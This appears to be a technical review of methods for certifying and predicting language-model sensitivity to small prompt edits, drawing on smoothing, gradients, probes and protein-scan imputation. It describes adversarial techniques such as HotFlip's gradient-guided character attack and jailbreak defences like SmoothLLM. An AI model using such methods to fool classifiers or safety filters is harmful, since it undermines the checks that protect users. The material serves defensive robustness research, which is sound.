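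3. Suppose the original answer leads its rival by a − 0.5b. The lead is then at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. It is always positive, so no edit can change the answer.

The true minimum is higher, at 0.75. The calculation combined the smallest a, which occurs only at x₁ = 1, with the largest b, which occurs only at x₁ = 2, and no input has both values. If the lead were a − b instead, the calculated limit would be −0.5, which gives no certificate, even though the true lead never falls below 0.5. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that some edit flips the answer. The gap between the calculated limit and the true minimum tends to grow with every layer.

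For text, the choice of the first region matters a great deal, because ranges wide enough to include every single-character edit also include texts in which every character has changed at once. Huang and colleagues instead used only the weighted averages of the original text and its single-edit versions. They passed each version through the first layer and took ranges from the outputs.

With ordinary networks the ranges were still too wide to prove much, so the researchers trained networks for worst-case accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. An ordinary network labelled 79.8% of film reviews correctly before any edit, but only 10.3% correctly under every combination of up to three typos. The specially trained network scored 74.2% and 73.1%. On news articles with up to two typos, the figures were 89.5% and 65.1% for the ordinary network, and 87.6% and 87.1% for the specially trained one.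 The second figure in each pair comes from exhaustive checking, so the training made the networks more robust, not just easier to prove things about.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed a faster method. They calculate a Lipschitz constant G, a limit on how much one edit can change the lead. If the lead is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can lower the lead by at most 2, so they cannot change the answer. In general, the certificate covers lead/G edits, rounded down.

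They compared the three methods on networks with one convolutional layer, which scans short stretches of characters. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each method proved that the network gives the right label under every single-character edit, and the average time per text. The results for each dataset are for the most accurate of three versions of the network.

| Texts | Right before edits | Every edit run | Intervals | Lipschitz limit |
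|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74.8 | 62.1 (29 s) | 29.1 (32 s) | 38.8 (0.010 s) |
| Film-review sentences | 70.0 | 48.8 (4 s) | 16.1 (5 s) | 14.6 (0.005 s) |
| Full film reviews | 74.6 | 67.4 (130 s) | 61.5 (138 s) | 31.4 (0.005 s) |
| Real and fake news | 100 | 86.7 (972 s) | 85.3 (990 s) | 85.3 (0.017 s) |

Using intervals took slightly longer than running the network on every edit, and it proved less. Each edited text still had to go through the first layer, which accounts for most of the computation in these networks. So intervals have no advantage for single edits to a small network's input. They save time when several edits are made at once, because the number of combinations grows very quickly.

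The Lipschitz limit is thousands of times faster, but it needs a network built to keep G small, and such networks are less accurate. With ordinary training, the same kind of network labelled 86 to 89% of film-review sentences correctly, but the method could certify none of them.

None of this carries over directly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that their method cannot handle tokenizers and that a transformer has no finite G. Transformers also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and it is difficult to set tight limits on these products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves these limits. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the same one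 of these two limits. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average, (1 − α)q + αk, and tune α separately for each product.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with one to six layers, and on TinyBERT, which has four. On the six-layer models, it could certify a region up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. But the region extends only a small distance around one word's embedding, so it covers a substitute word only if its embedding is that close, and it does not cover deletions or insertions. Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is at a very early stage.

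### Taking a vote over altered copies

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the model's internals, so the size of the model matters only for the cost. The tester makes many randomly altered copies of the input, has the model classify each, and takes the most common answer. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, a different group from the 2019 one, make the copies by deleting tokens:

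1. Delete each token with probability p, independently of the others, and repeat this to get many copies.
2. Classify every copy. The class with the most votes is the answer.
3. Make a second set of copies and use it to calculate μ, a lower confidence limit on the winner's share of the votes.
4. After any r edits, the winner's share is at least μ − 1 + pʳ. If this is above one half, the answer cannot change.

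When an edit substitutes one token, the random deletion removes that token with probability p, leaving the same text that the same deletion would leave from the original prompt. One substitution can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p of the votes, and r substitutions can affect at most 1 − pʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that the limit also holds for insertions and deletions.

Suppose p is 0.9 and μ is 0.98. After one edit the winner still has at least 88% of the votes, and after six it has at least 51%. After seven, the guaranteed minimum falls below half, to 46%, so the certificate covers six edits. Unlike the 3/n rule for randomly tested edits, it covers every possible set of six. The calculated μ may be too high, with a small probability that the tester sets in advance.

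The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original model. If a user sends the whole prompt to the original model once, a single typo may still flip the answer. To get the guarantee, the user has to run the model on all the copies each time and accept the vote as the answer.

*RS-Del* tested the method on MalConv, a convolutional network that decides from a program's bytes whether it is malicious. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted from each copy, the smoothed version classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. For 91% of files, its answer was correct and certified against any 128 byte edits. This took about a thousand runs per file, whereas exhaustive checking would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸. On a second set of files, accuracy fell more, from 98.9% for the ordinary network to 86.9% for the smoothed version with 99% of the bytes deleted.

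The formula is less useful for prompts, which are much shorter than program files. Even if every copy votes the same way, the winner's share after one edit is only guaranteed to be p, so p must be above one half. This means the tester has to delete more than half of the prompt to certify a single edit of any kind. At p = 0.9, a 100-token prompt shrinks to about ten tokens, which may be enough to recognise spam, but few questions could still be answered.

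Long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens than short ones and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate as texts get longer. It uses RoBERTa, a transformer far smaller than current language models, to classify reviews, spam and unreliable news, with 1,000 copies of each text to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it. The average number of edits covered was more than 50% higher than with earlier methods, while accuracy fell by 0 to 2%.

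They also report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of a few hundred tokens, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million, so this growth amounts to only four or five extra edits.

Smoothing can also certify large language models that act as classifiers. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether requests were harmful, and smoothed it by replacing tokens at random. The certificates covered an average of 2.02 token substitutions. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 6.41 when an attacker could change only tokens added at the end. They also proved that a stronger certificate would require knowing more about the model than its average score on the randomly altered copies.

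### Edits that should change the answer

A certified answer stays the same under every edit in the set, even if an edit changes which answer is correct. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier certified against any one-word change to the first sentence must give both sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong. One remedy is to limit the edit set to synonyms, as several earlier methods do.

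Some edits, such as changing "max" to "min", change the task and therefore the correct answer. Exhaustive checking handles these edits better than a smoothing certificate does, because the tester can state the expected behaviour for each edit. A smoothing certificate covers every input within a given number of edits, so the tester cannot exempt the few that change the task.

### Certificates for generated text

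The main objection to certificates is that they exist mostly for classifiers and narrow edit sets, while people mostly use language models to write text. Many certificates, including those in *CluCERT* (2025), cover only substitutions.

Proofs are even harder for long outputs because each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains this difficulty for attacks on training data, and the same difficulty applies to prompts. A guarantee for the tenth token holds only if the first nine have not changed. Requiring every token to stay the same is possible in principle, but a harmless rewording would then count as a failure.

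The best reply so far is to certify a judgement about the output instead of its wording. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues use a second classifier, called an oracle, to sort the outputs into classes, and take the vote over those classes. The guarantee holds as long as the oracle's error rate has a known limit. They also calculate that smoothing can work with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples at little loss. Chen and colleagues describe a similar scheme for safety, mathematics and code, but they certified only classifiers and expect the scheme to remain difficult in practice.

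Other methods give a weaker guarantee. SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that make a model break its safety rules, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that such a prompt always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks succeed less often as more characters change, with no sharp cutoff, and assumes only that they fail with probability at least 1 − ε after that many changes. This is more realistic, but the evidence for it comes from known attacks, and a new one may behave differently. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates", which need less computation but whose guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

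For code, a set of tests can check the output, so the remaining obstacle is the input. With 65% of the tokens deleted, a certificate for one edit requires at least 85% of the copies to produce a working program. In Ismailov and Asanova's deletion tests, models reached about that rate on well-known problems, but only with the original function name, and an unfamiliar task would probably be harder. A tester who wants proof about a particular coding prompt therefore has little choice but to fix the arithmetic, list the edits and run them all.

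## Predicting an edit's effect from the model's internals

A tester who has the model's weights can estimate an edit's effect without testing it. The rate at which the score changes with each number representing the input gives rough estimates for millions of substitutions at once. For long outputs, a probe on the model's activations can predict the result before the model writes anything. Commercial services hide these internals, so a tester may have to use these methods on a smaller public model and hope the results hold for the commercial model.

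### The first-order approximation

Let S be the score, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient of S at a position is a list of rates, one for each number in that token's embedding. Each rate is how fast S changes as that number rises slightly. If an edit replaces token a with token b at position i, its estimated effect is

ΔS ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and gᵢ is the gradient at position i. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This is a first-order approximation because it treats the model as a straight line near the original prompt.

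Three steps give an estimate for every substitution:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and compute S. This is the forward pass.
2. Work back through the layers to find the gradient at every position. This backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass.
3. Multiply each gradient by every embedding in the vocabulary, and subtract the value for the original token.

For a 100-token prompt and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the third step takes about 41 billion multiplications to cover all 9,999,900 substitutions. Running a 7-billion-parameter model once on the same prompt takes roughly 700 billion.

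The method goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to attack a news classifier that read text one character at a time. In an article about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World to Sci/Tech. Before the edit, the classifier gave the right label a probability of only 57%. After it, the classifier gave the wrong label 95%. In the main experiment, the attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and it recomputed the gradient after each change. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the wrong label had to reach a probability of 90%.

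An attack succeeds if it finds one harmful set of edits, so this success rate does not show that most of the estimates were accurate. The exhaustive check of film reviews also showed that HotFlip can miss many harmful combinations of typos.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to a model's written reasoning to find the word changes that would make it hardest for another model to learn from the text.

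### Where the estimate goes wrong

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and a substitution changes the embedding by (0.5, 1.0). The estimated effect is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.

But the gradient itself changes on the way from one token to the other. The rate at which it changes is the curvature. If the curvature is 2 along the first axis and 0.6 along the second, the true effect is

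0 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + ½ × 0.6 × 1.0² = 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55.

If S is the log-probability of an answer, the edit raises the answer's probability by a factor of 1.7, for example from 40% to 69%, an increase the estimate did not predict.

A smaller change in the embedding would reduce the error. Half the change would cut the curvature's contribution to a quarter, about 0.14. But there is usually no token halfway between two others, and a small change to the text can cause a large change inside the model. In the news classifier, changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's internal representation so far that its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral".

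A linear approximation accurately predicts the effects of some changes inside a language model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) gradually shrank one token's activations at one layer and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer to a maths problem. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the prediction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimated the effect of replacing one internal state with another, with a median error between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. The approximation was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through a curve that flattens at high values.

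These median errors are small, but the worst errors could be much larger, and neither experiment swapped one token for another. A token swap changes the input to the first layer, so its effect depends on the curvature of the whole model.

One way to reduce the error is to take the gradient halfway between the two embeddings. In the two-number example, the halfway gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which gives exactly 0.55 because the curvature is constant. In theory this should usually help, though *Whose Effect Is It?* reports one task for each Llama model in which the ordinary estimate was significantly closer. The method saves no time in a scan, because every substitution has a different halfway point and would need its own forward and backward pass, which takes longer than running the edited prompt.

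Biologists use the same formula to estimate the effect of every single-letter change to an RNA sequence. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes a known failure called gradient saturation, in which the gradient at the original input poorly predicts the effect of a full substitution. The paper addresses this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input to the original. The same line can be used for every edit, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of edits, but the result depends on the choice of baseline.

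### Shortlists, insertions and long outputs

Researchers who use the estimates tend not to rely on them alone. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token in a written solution contributes to the score that another model gives it. They did this by estimating the effect of replacing each token with a neutral one, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. They warn that such estimates can be "inherently noisy or imprecise", and use them only to adjust the overall score. They also got better training results when they used only the size of each estimate and ignored its sign. They suggest that the signed estimates did worse because of an imbalance between positive and negative values, so the signs themselves may not have been wrong. In a scan the sign matters, because it separates edits that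 help from edits that harm.

A safer approach is to use the estimates to choose a shortlist of edits, then run those edits. When Chan and colleagues looked for damaging tokens, they ran the 50 with the highest estimates at each position and kept the most damaging one. For a 100-token prompt, that would take 5,000 runs instead of ten million.

The tokens chosen using the gradient did more damage than random ones, but this does not show how much the gradient helped. The comparison used only one random token per position, and the most damaging of 50 random tokens would also do more damage than a single one. A fair test would also try 50 random tokens at each position and keep the most damaging.

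The formula also assumes that an edit replaces one token with another. When a typo turns "doctor" into two tokens, "doct" and "ro", the edited prompt has an extra position, for which the original run provides no gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues handled an inserted character by treating every later character in the word as a further substitution. In a language model, a token inserted near the start of a 100-token prompt would shift almost all the others, so the estimate would add up nearly 100 large jumps. The method therefore helps little with the 10.1 million insertions, which make up about half of the full edit set. Deletions are easier because a tester can approximate them by swapping in a neutral token.

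Long outputs are also a problem because S must change smoothly with the embeddings, and a program's pass-or-fail test result doesn't. The tester can use the log-probability of the next token instead, but one early token can change the rest of the output. In the archive task from the coding scan, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" removed a security check. The original program opened with a "try" block and the new one with an "if" statement. A gradient might show that the edit makes "if" more likely at that point, but it wouldn't show that a program beginning with "if" will lack the check.

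### A Taylor account of prompt sensitivity

The same approximation may help to explain why wording matters so much. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's internal states for the two prompts at some layer, Δh the difference between them, and g the gradient of the correct next token's log-probability at h₀. Their argument has three steps:

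1. A Taylor expansion splits the change in log-probability into a straight-line part, g · Δh, and a remainder due to curvature.
2. If Δh is small, the remainder is much smaller still, so they drop it.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · Δh cannot be larger than the length of g times the length of Δh. This product is their upper limit on the change.

The limit applies only to the straight-line part of the change, so the true change can exceed it. In the two-number example, the lengths are about 0.447 and 1.118. Their product gives a limit of 0.5, but the true change is 0.55.

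Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets and one dataset of open-ended instructions, taking 500 items from each. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal states of prompts with the same meaning rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still grew. An image classifier brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push prompts with the same meaning apart.

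Two problems weaken this comparison. The image classifier's vectors were first scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, and some of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer in later layers. The change in the output is also the same whichever layer the calculation starts from, so a true limit that was low at any one layer would hold even if the limits calculated from other layers were much higher.

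The comparison of different edits is more useful to a tester. Typos usually moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether synonyms or changes in token order move it further. Within each family, models with a higher average limit also gave answers that varied more between right and wrong across wordings. But each family had only two or three models, and a straight-line fit to two models is always perfect.

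In another experiment, they overwrote one prompt's internal state with the other's partway through the model. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the two prompts' log-probabilities originally differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of 12 in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference between the states therefore causes much of the difference in output. The later replacement unsurprisingly narrowed the gap more, since it left less of the first prompt's own calculation.

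The prompts also differed by more than one edit. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end after the last option, where a model's next token may be a line break instead of a letter. This difference may explain part of the gap.

None of this saves a tester any runs, because finding h₁ requires a forward pass on the edited prompt, and that pass already gives the exact log-probability of the next token.

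### Probes on hidden states

A forward pass over the prompt can still save time when the output is long. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the edited prompt alone, whether the program the model was about to write would work and be secure. Each probe took as input the model's activations at one layer (the hidden state) at the prompt's last token, where they can reflect the whole prompt.

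As probes, they tried logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, and a small neural network. After choosing the best layer and settings for each model, they trained a separate probe for each task on 80% of the edits and tested it on the other 20%. They left out tasks in which fewer than 10% of the edits changed the outcome, because the probe would have had too few examples of a change.

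The average AUC was about 0.70 for each model, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. It depended on the kind of security flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Mean AUC | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of input | 0.753 | 0.857 (exhausting resources) | 0.640 (XPath injection) |
| Insecure defaults | 0.674 | 0.761 (AES encryption) | 0.584 (DSA encryption keys) |

The first group contains flaws such as passing a user's text straight into a database command. The usual fix adds a check, which changes the program's structure. In the second group, the fix is typically one safer value, such as a longer key. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines the structure before it starts writing but determines single values only when it reaches them, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains less information about those values. The exceptions fit this explanation,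 since fixing the AES flaw takes several new statements, while fixing XPath injection changes only the text of a query.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.009, but the researchers sorted the flaws by hand, and they describe the groups by where the high and low AUCs fell. If they formed the groups after seeing the results, the p-value overstates the evidence. The researchers propose testing the explanation directly by training probes on hidden states while the model is writing. If the explanation is right, those probes should predict insecure defaults much better.

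A probe's training data could include other edits to the words it is tested on. Its predictions may therefore depend partly on which word changed, and they might be less accurate for a word with no edits in the training data.

With a probe, the model still has to read each edited prompt, but it doesn't have to generate an output to be scored. This saves a lot of computation per edit, because reading a 100-token prompt takes one forward pass, while writing a 300-token program takes about 300 more. But the probe's training examples need full runs. Training on 80% of 1,800 edits takes 1,440 full runs and leaves only 360 edits to predict. The 10% rule also excludes any prompt with fewer than 180 flips, such as the running example, which has 40. To save much work, a probe would have to learn from far fewer edits or work on prompts it wasn't trained on.

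### Smaller models as stand-ins

When a model's internals are hidden, a tester can use a smaller model to find sensitive words. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) did this for Polish in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*. They trained small classifiers on tasks such as judging reviews and spotting unfair contract terms, and used them to rank the words in each text by importance. They then put errors into the one to ten highest-ranked words and gave the altered texts to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

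On the small classifiers themselves, the ranking helped if the ranking method was good. The best method overall was SHAP, which estimates a word's importance from how the output changes when different combinations of words are missing. A keyboard error in the word SHAP ranked highest caused one classifier to get 5.3% of its previously correct answers wrong. The figure was 2.9% with a ranking based on the plain gradient, and across the tests such rankings did about as well as choosing words at random. These results don't test HotFlip's formula, because the plain gradient doesn't account for the replacement.

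It is unclear whether the rankings carry over to the larger models. Keyboard errors in the top-ranked words made Mistral 7B wrong on 3% to 35% of the texts it had previously got right, depending on the dataset. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues show no results for errors in random words on the larger models, and those might have done as much damage. Llama 3.1 8B also judged only 45% of the contract clauses correctly when there were two options, about what guessing would achieve, so its 33% failure rate there means little. Another reason for doubt is that Rauba and colleagues found low agreement between models' word rankings.

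The ranking of error types by damage carried over much better from the small model to the larger ones. When the published rates are averaged over the five datasets, the ranking of the ten types on the small RoBERTa classifier has a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with the ranking on each of the three larger models. Misread characters did the most damage on all four models, and missing accents did the least. Much of the agreement comes from three types that did little damage on any model, and some of those edits may have changed nothing, because removing accents has no effect on a word without them. A small model may still help a tester decide which types of edit to run first.

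A simple way to test whether word rankings carry over is to make the same kinds of edits to top-ranked words and to random words, run both sets on the target model, and compare the flip rates. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, about 430 edits in each set would give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference.

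## Predicting an edit's effect from the results of other edits

A tester who cannot see inside the model can still use the results of edits already run. If one typo in a word changed the answer, other edits to that word may change it too. If deletions do harm at most tested positions, they probably do harm at untested ones. Imputation uses such patterns to predict the empty cells of the response grid. Protein scientists have filled in their grids this way for years, while language-model researchers have mostly used imputation on tables of benchmark scores.

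### The additive model

The simplest method gives each position and each kind of edit a fixed effect and adds them up:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the result of edit kind j at position i, μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is how far position i lies above or below that mean, and bⱼ is the same for edit kind j. In this made-up grid, each number is the share of runs in which the edit changed the outcome:

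| Position | One letter changed | Word deleted | Similar word put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | not tested |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For both kinds of edit that the tester ran at positions A and B, the score at A is 0.10 lower. Under the model, this gap is the same for every kind of edit, so the prediction for the empty cell is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The formula gives the same result, since μ (about 0.317), the effect of position A (−0.05) and the effect of putting in a similar word (about 0.133) add up to 0.40.

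Now suppose the word at position A is "max" and the similar word is "min". The edit reverses the task, and the true value is 0.95. Nothing in the other five cells indicates this, because the effect comes from one particular pair of words. The additive model has no term for such an effect, so testing more positions would make μ and the other effects more precise but leave the prediction far too low.

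The model's advantage is that it has few numbers to estimate. For a grid of 100 positions and 18 kinds of edit, it has 117: one mean, 99 position effects and 17 edit effects. The last effect in each set follows from the others because each set adds up to zero. A tester with 300 results therefore has about 2.6 results for each number to be estimated.

This works only if each column holds the same edit in every row, and in the coding scan behind the 1,800-edit example it did not. Sternfeld and colleagues put in random letters and drew each replacement token at random from the ten most similar to the original, so the fourth one-letter change to one word does not correspond to the fourth one-letter change to another. In effect, their grid has three kinds of edit with six examples of each, and for a given word an additive model would predict the same value for all six examples of a kind. It could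 identify a sensitive word, but not which of the six edits would cause a flip. A tester who plans to impute results should choose edits that are the same for every word, such as deleting it, doubling its first letter or writing it in capitals.

### Low-rank models and similar edits

In the additive model, a sensitive position is more sensitive to every kind of edit by the same amount. A low-rank model allows one position to be sensitive to spelling and another to meaning. It gives each position and each kind of edit a short list of numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products:

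yᵢⱼ = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + …

The rank is the number of products. Take a rank of 2, and suppose the first number is about spelling and the second about meaning. The word "max" has sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a surname has 0.6 and 0.1. A typo has values of 1 and 0.1, because it mainly affects spelling, and a swap for a neighbouring word has 0 and 1. The predictions are then:

| Position | Typo | Neighbouring word put in |
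|---|---|---|
| "max" | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Surname | 0.61 | 0.10 |

No additive model can fit these four values, because going from the typo to the swap adds 0.71 in one row and subtracts 0.51 in the other.

In practice, software finds the numbers that best fit the measured cells, and those numbers may not have such a clear meaning. A rank-2 model of the 100-by-18 grid has 232 free numbers, so 300 results would barely determine them. The model would also get the effect of "min" wrong unless the tester had already run another edit that changed the meaning at that position.

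Some tables of language-model results have a low rank. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected the published scores of 188 models on 316 benchmarks. Only 7.6% of the 59,408 cells were filled, and the score matrix was effectively rank 2. The filled cells were mostly popular models on popular benchmarks, which breaks the usual assumption that the known cells are a random sample. A prompt tester can avoid this problem by choosing at random which cells to fill.

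Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a low rank in a different table. Its rows are prompts, its columns are possible responses, and its entries come from the logits, the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. But each edited prompt adds a new row to such a table, and if the edit is untested, that row is empty. A low rank helps to complete a row only once part of it is known. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) reports that logits have much more of this structure than probabilities. A tester who can get logits may therefore do better to impute them than to impute passes and failures.

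A third method predicts an edit's effect from the results of similar edits at the same position. If edit k had the result yₖ and has a similarity of wₖ to the untested edit, the prediction is

Σ wₖyₖ / Σ wₖ.

Suppose a tester wants to predict the result of replacing "largest" with "biggest" in a prompt. The tester has already tried "greatest", with a result of 0.05, and "smallest", with a result of 0.95. If their similarities to "biggest" are 0.9 and 0.8, the prediction, an average weighted by similarity, is 0.47, though the true value is probably close to 0.05. The method needs a similarity measure that separates synonyms from opposites, and embeddings often fail to do so.

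All three methods use patterns shared between cells. A tester can also use sparse recovery, which relies on the fact that most edits have no effect.

### How protein scientists measure and fill in a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 kinds, so each position has 19 possible substitutions. Deep mutational scanning measures as many of them as possible in one experiment. Weile, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for exhaustively mapping functional missense variants*, did this for four human proteins. For the first, UBE2I, the main steps were:

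1. Make a large pool of copies of the gene with random amino acid changes.
2. Put the copies into yeast cells whose own version of the gene stops working at 37°C. At that temperature, a cell can grow only if its human protein works.
3. Use DNA sequencing to count how common each change is before and after the cells grow. Changes that damage the protein become rarer.
4. Rescale the results so that 0 means no working protein and 1 means a normal one.

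Each copy of UBE2I had 2.1 changes on average, so this is not strictly a single-edit scan. The score for a change is an average over many copies, most of which contain other changes too. Someone testing prompts can make exactly one edit at a time, so they don't need this averaging.

Sequencing detected 97% of the roughly 3,000 possible changes to UBE2I in the pool. Some were too rare at the start for the team to reliably measure a further decline, which left 2,563 good measurements, or 85% of the possible changes. For the other proteins, the share was between 64% and 89%. Such gaps are normal, and only 44 of the 841 published score sets that Polunina, Maier and Rubin (2026) checked in *VEFill* were complete.

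To fill the gaps, Weile and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used four types of information about each change:

- the scores of other changes at the same position, with more weight on the more reliable ones
- how much the position varies between species, and how readily evolution swaps the two amino acids
- the amino acids' mass and their tendency to repel water
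- whether the position lies inside the protein, on its surface or where it touches another protein.

The average score of the other changes at the same position was among the most useful predictors. The team then hid a tenth of the measurements at a time and predicted them from the rest. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.33, about the same as the experiment's own error.

The error later fell to 0.24, mostly because the team changed the scores, not because the imputation method improved. Some changes to the human protein made the yeast grow better than the normal version did. A comparison with related proteins in other species suggested that these changes would be harmful in humans, so the team rescored them as harmful, which may well be more correct. The model had already tended to predict low values for these changes, so the new scores were closer to its predictions.

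The predictions were poor when less than about 5% of the grid had been measured. They improved sharply at around 10% and slowly after that. In the 1,800-edit example, 5% and 10% would be 90 and 180 tests, though nobody has checked whether prompts follow the same pattern. The predictions were also significantly worse when the training data contained only the amino acid changes that a single-letter change in the DNA can produce. A prompt tester who trained a predictor only on typos might have similar trouble predicting the effects of word swaps.

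### Refining noisy measurements

Weile and colleagues also used the predictions to correct measurements they did not fully trust. If m is the measured score, p the predicted one, and σₘ and σₚ their standard errors, the refined score is

(m/σₘ² + p/σₚ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σₚ²).

Suppose the measured score is 0.40 and the predicted score is 0.70 with an error of 0.24. The refined score is 0.58 if the measurement has an error of 0.30, but 0.41 if that error is 0.05, so refinement hardly changes a score that was measured well. In the UBE2I map, refinement changed 90% of the scores by less than 0.025. The team found only six poorly measured changes that also had an accurate measurement for comparison. In all six, refinement moved the score in the right direction, but only slightly.

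A prompt tester could use the same formula to improve estimates made from five runs per edit. But it would also understate the effects a scan is meant to find. If one edit causes failures at an otherwise safe position, the low prediction will pull the refined failure rate below the measured one. It would be safer to use refinement to decide which edits to run again, starting with those whose measured and predicted results differ most.

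### A map with more than a third of its scores missing

Imputation did harder work in *A proactive genotype-to-patient-phenotype map for cystathionine beta-synthase* (Sun, Weile and colleagues, 2020). Cystathionine beta-synthase is an enzyme, and people with harmful changes in it develop a rare disease that vitamin B6 can sometimes treat. The team therefore made one map with little vitamin B6 and one with a lot. The results were:

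| Map | Scores missing | Correlation of predicted with measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low vitamin B6 | 37% | 0.63 |
| High vitamin B6 | 39% | 0.64 |

The method was gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and its typical error was 0.28. Wu, Weile and colleagues (2019), in *A web application and service for imputing and visualizing missense variant effect maps*, had found it more accurate than random forests on all their maps. The most useful information was the average score of the three or four most similar amino acids at the same position, which the similarity method described above also uses.

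Sun and colleagues are generous in saying the predictions were about as good as the experiment itself. A correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the scores, while repeats of the experiment correlated with each other at 0.86 to 0.94. Sun and colleagues compare against earlier studies that tested changes one at a time. The map's measured scores had a correlation of at most 0.8 with one of those studies and a weaker correlation with another.

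When the team subtracted the low-vitamin scores from the high-vitamin ones, the differences based on imputed values also had fewer and smaller outliers. Averaging over neighbouring cells usually has this effect, and in a prompt scan the tester is often looking for outliers.

### Predicting proteins outside the training data

The earlier methods need a new model for every protein. VEFill, also based on gradient boosting, can learn from many proteins at once. Polunina and colleagues trained it on 136,854 changes in 140 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own), using measurements of the changed domains' stability that all came from one laboratory method. On the tenth of the domains they kept out of the training data, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.80.

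This sounds as if VEFill could predict the map of a protein nobody has measured, but one of its inputs was the average measured score at each position of the new protein. As printed, the formula for that average even includes the score that VEFill has to predict. That makes only a small difference when there are 19 scores per position, but it makes the result slightly too good. The shares of variation explained (R²) show how much the average contributes:

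| Information used | R² on new domains |
|---|---|
| Average measured score at the position | 0.53 |
| Embeddings from ESM-1v | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.63 |
| Best combination of all inputs | 0.64 |

ESM-1v is a language model trained on protein sequences instead of text. The position average alone was better than the embeddings alone, and the two together explained almost as much as the best model did.

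VEFill did worse when predicting a different outcome from the one it was trained on. With position averages included, its R² was between 0.55 and 0.80 on three other sets of stability measurements. On five sets that measured how well a protein functions, it ranged from 0.47 down to −0.13, where a negative value is worse than always predicting the overall mean. Two of the five were maps by Weile and colleagues, where the R² was 0.15 and 0.16. Without position averages, accuracy fell further, especially on these five sets. By analogy, a predictor trained on whether edited prompts still produce working code might predict poorly whether the code is secure.

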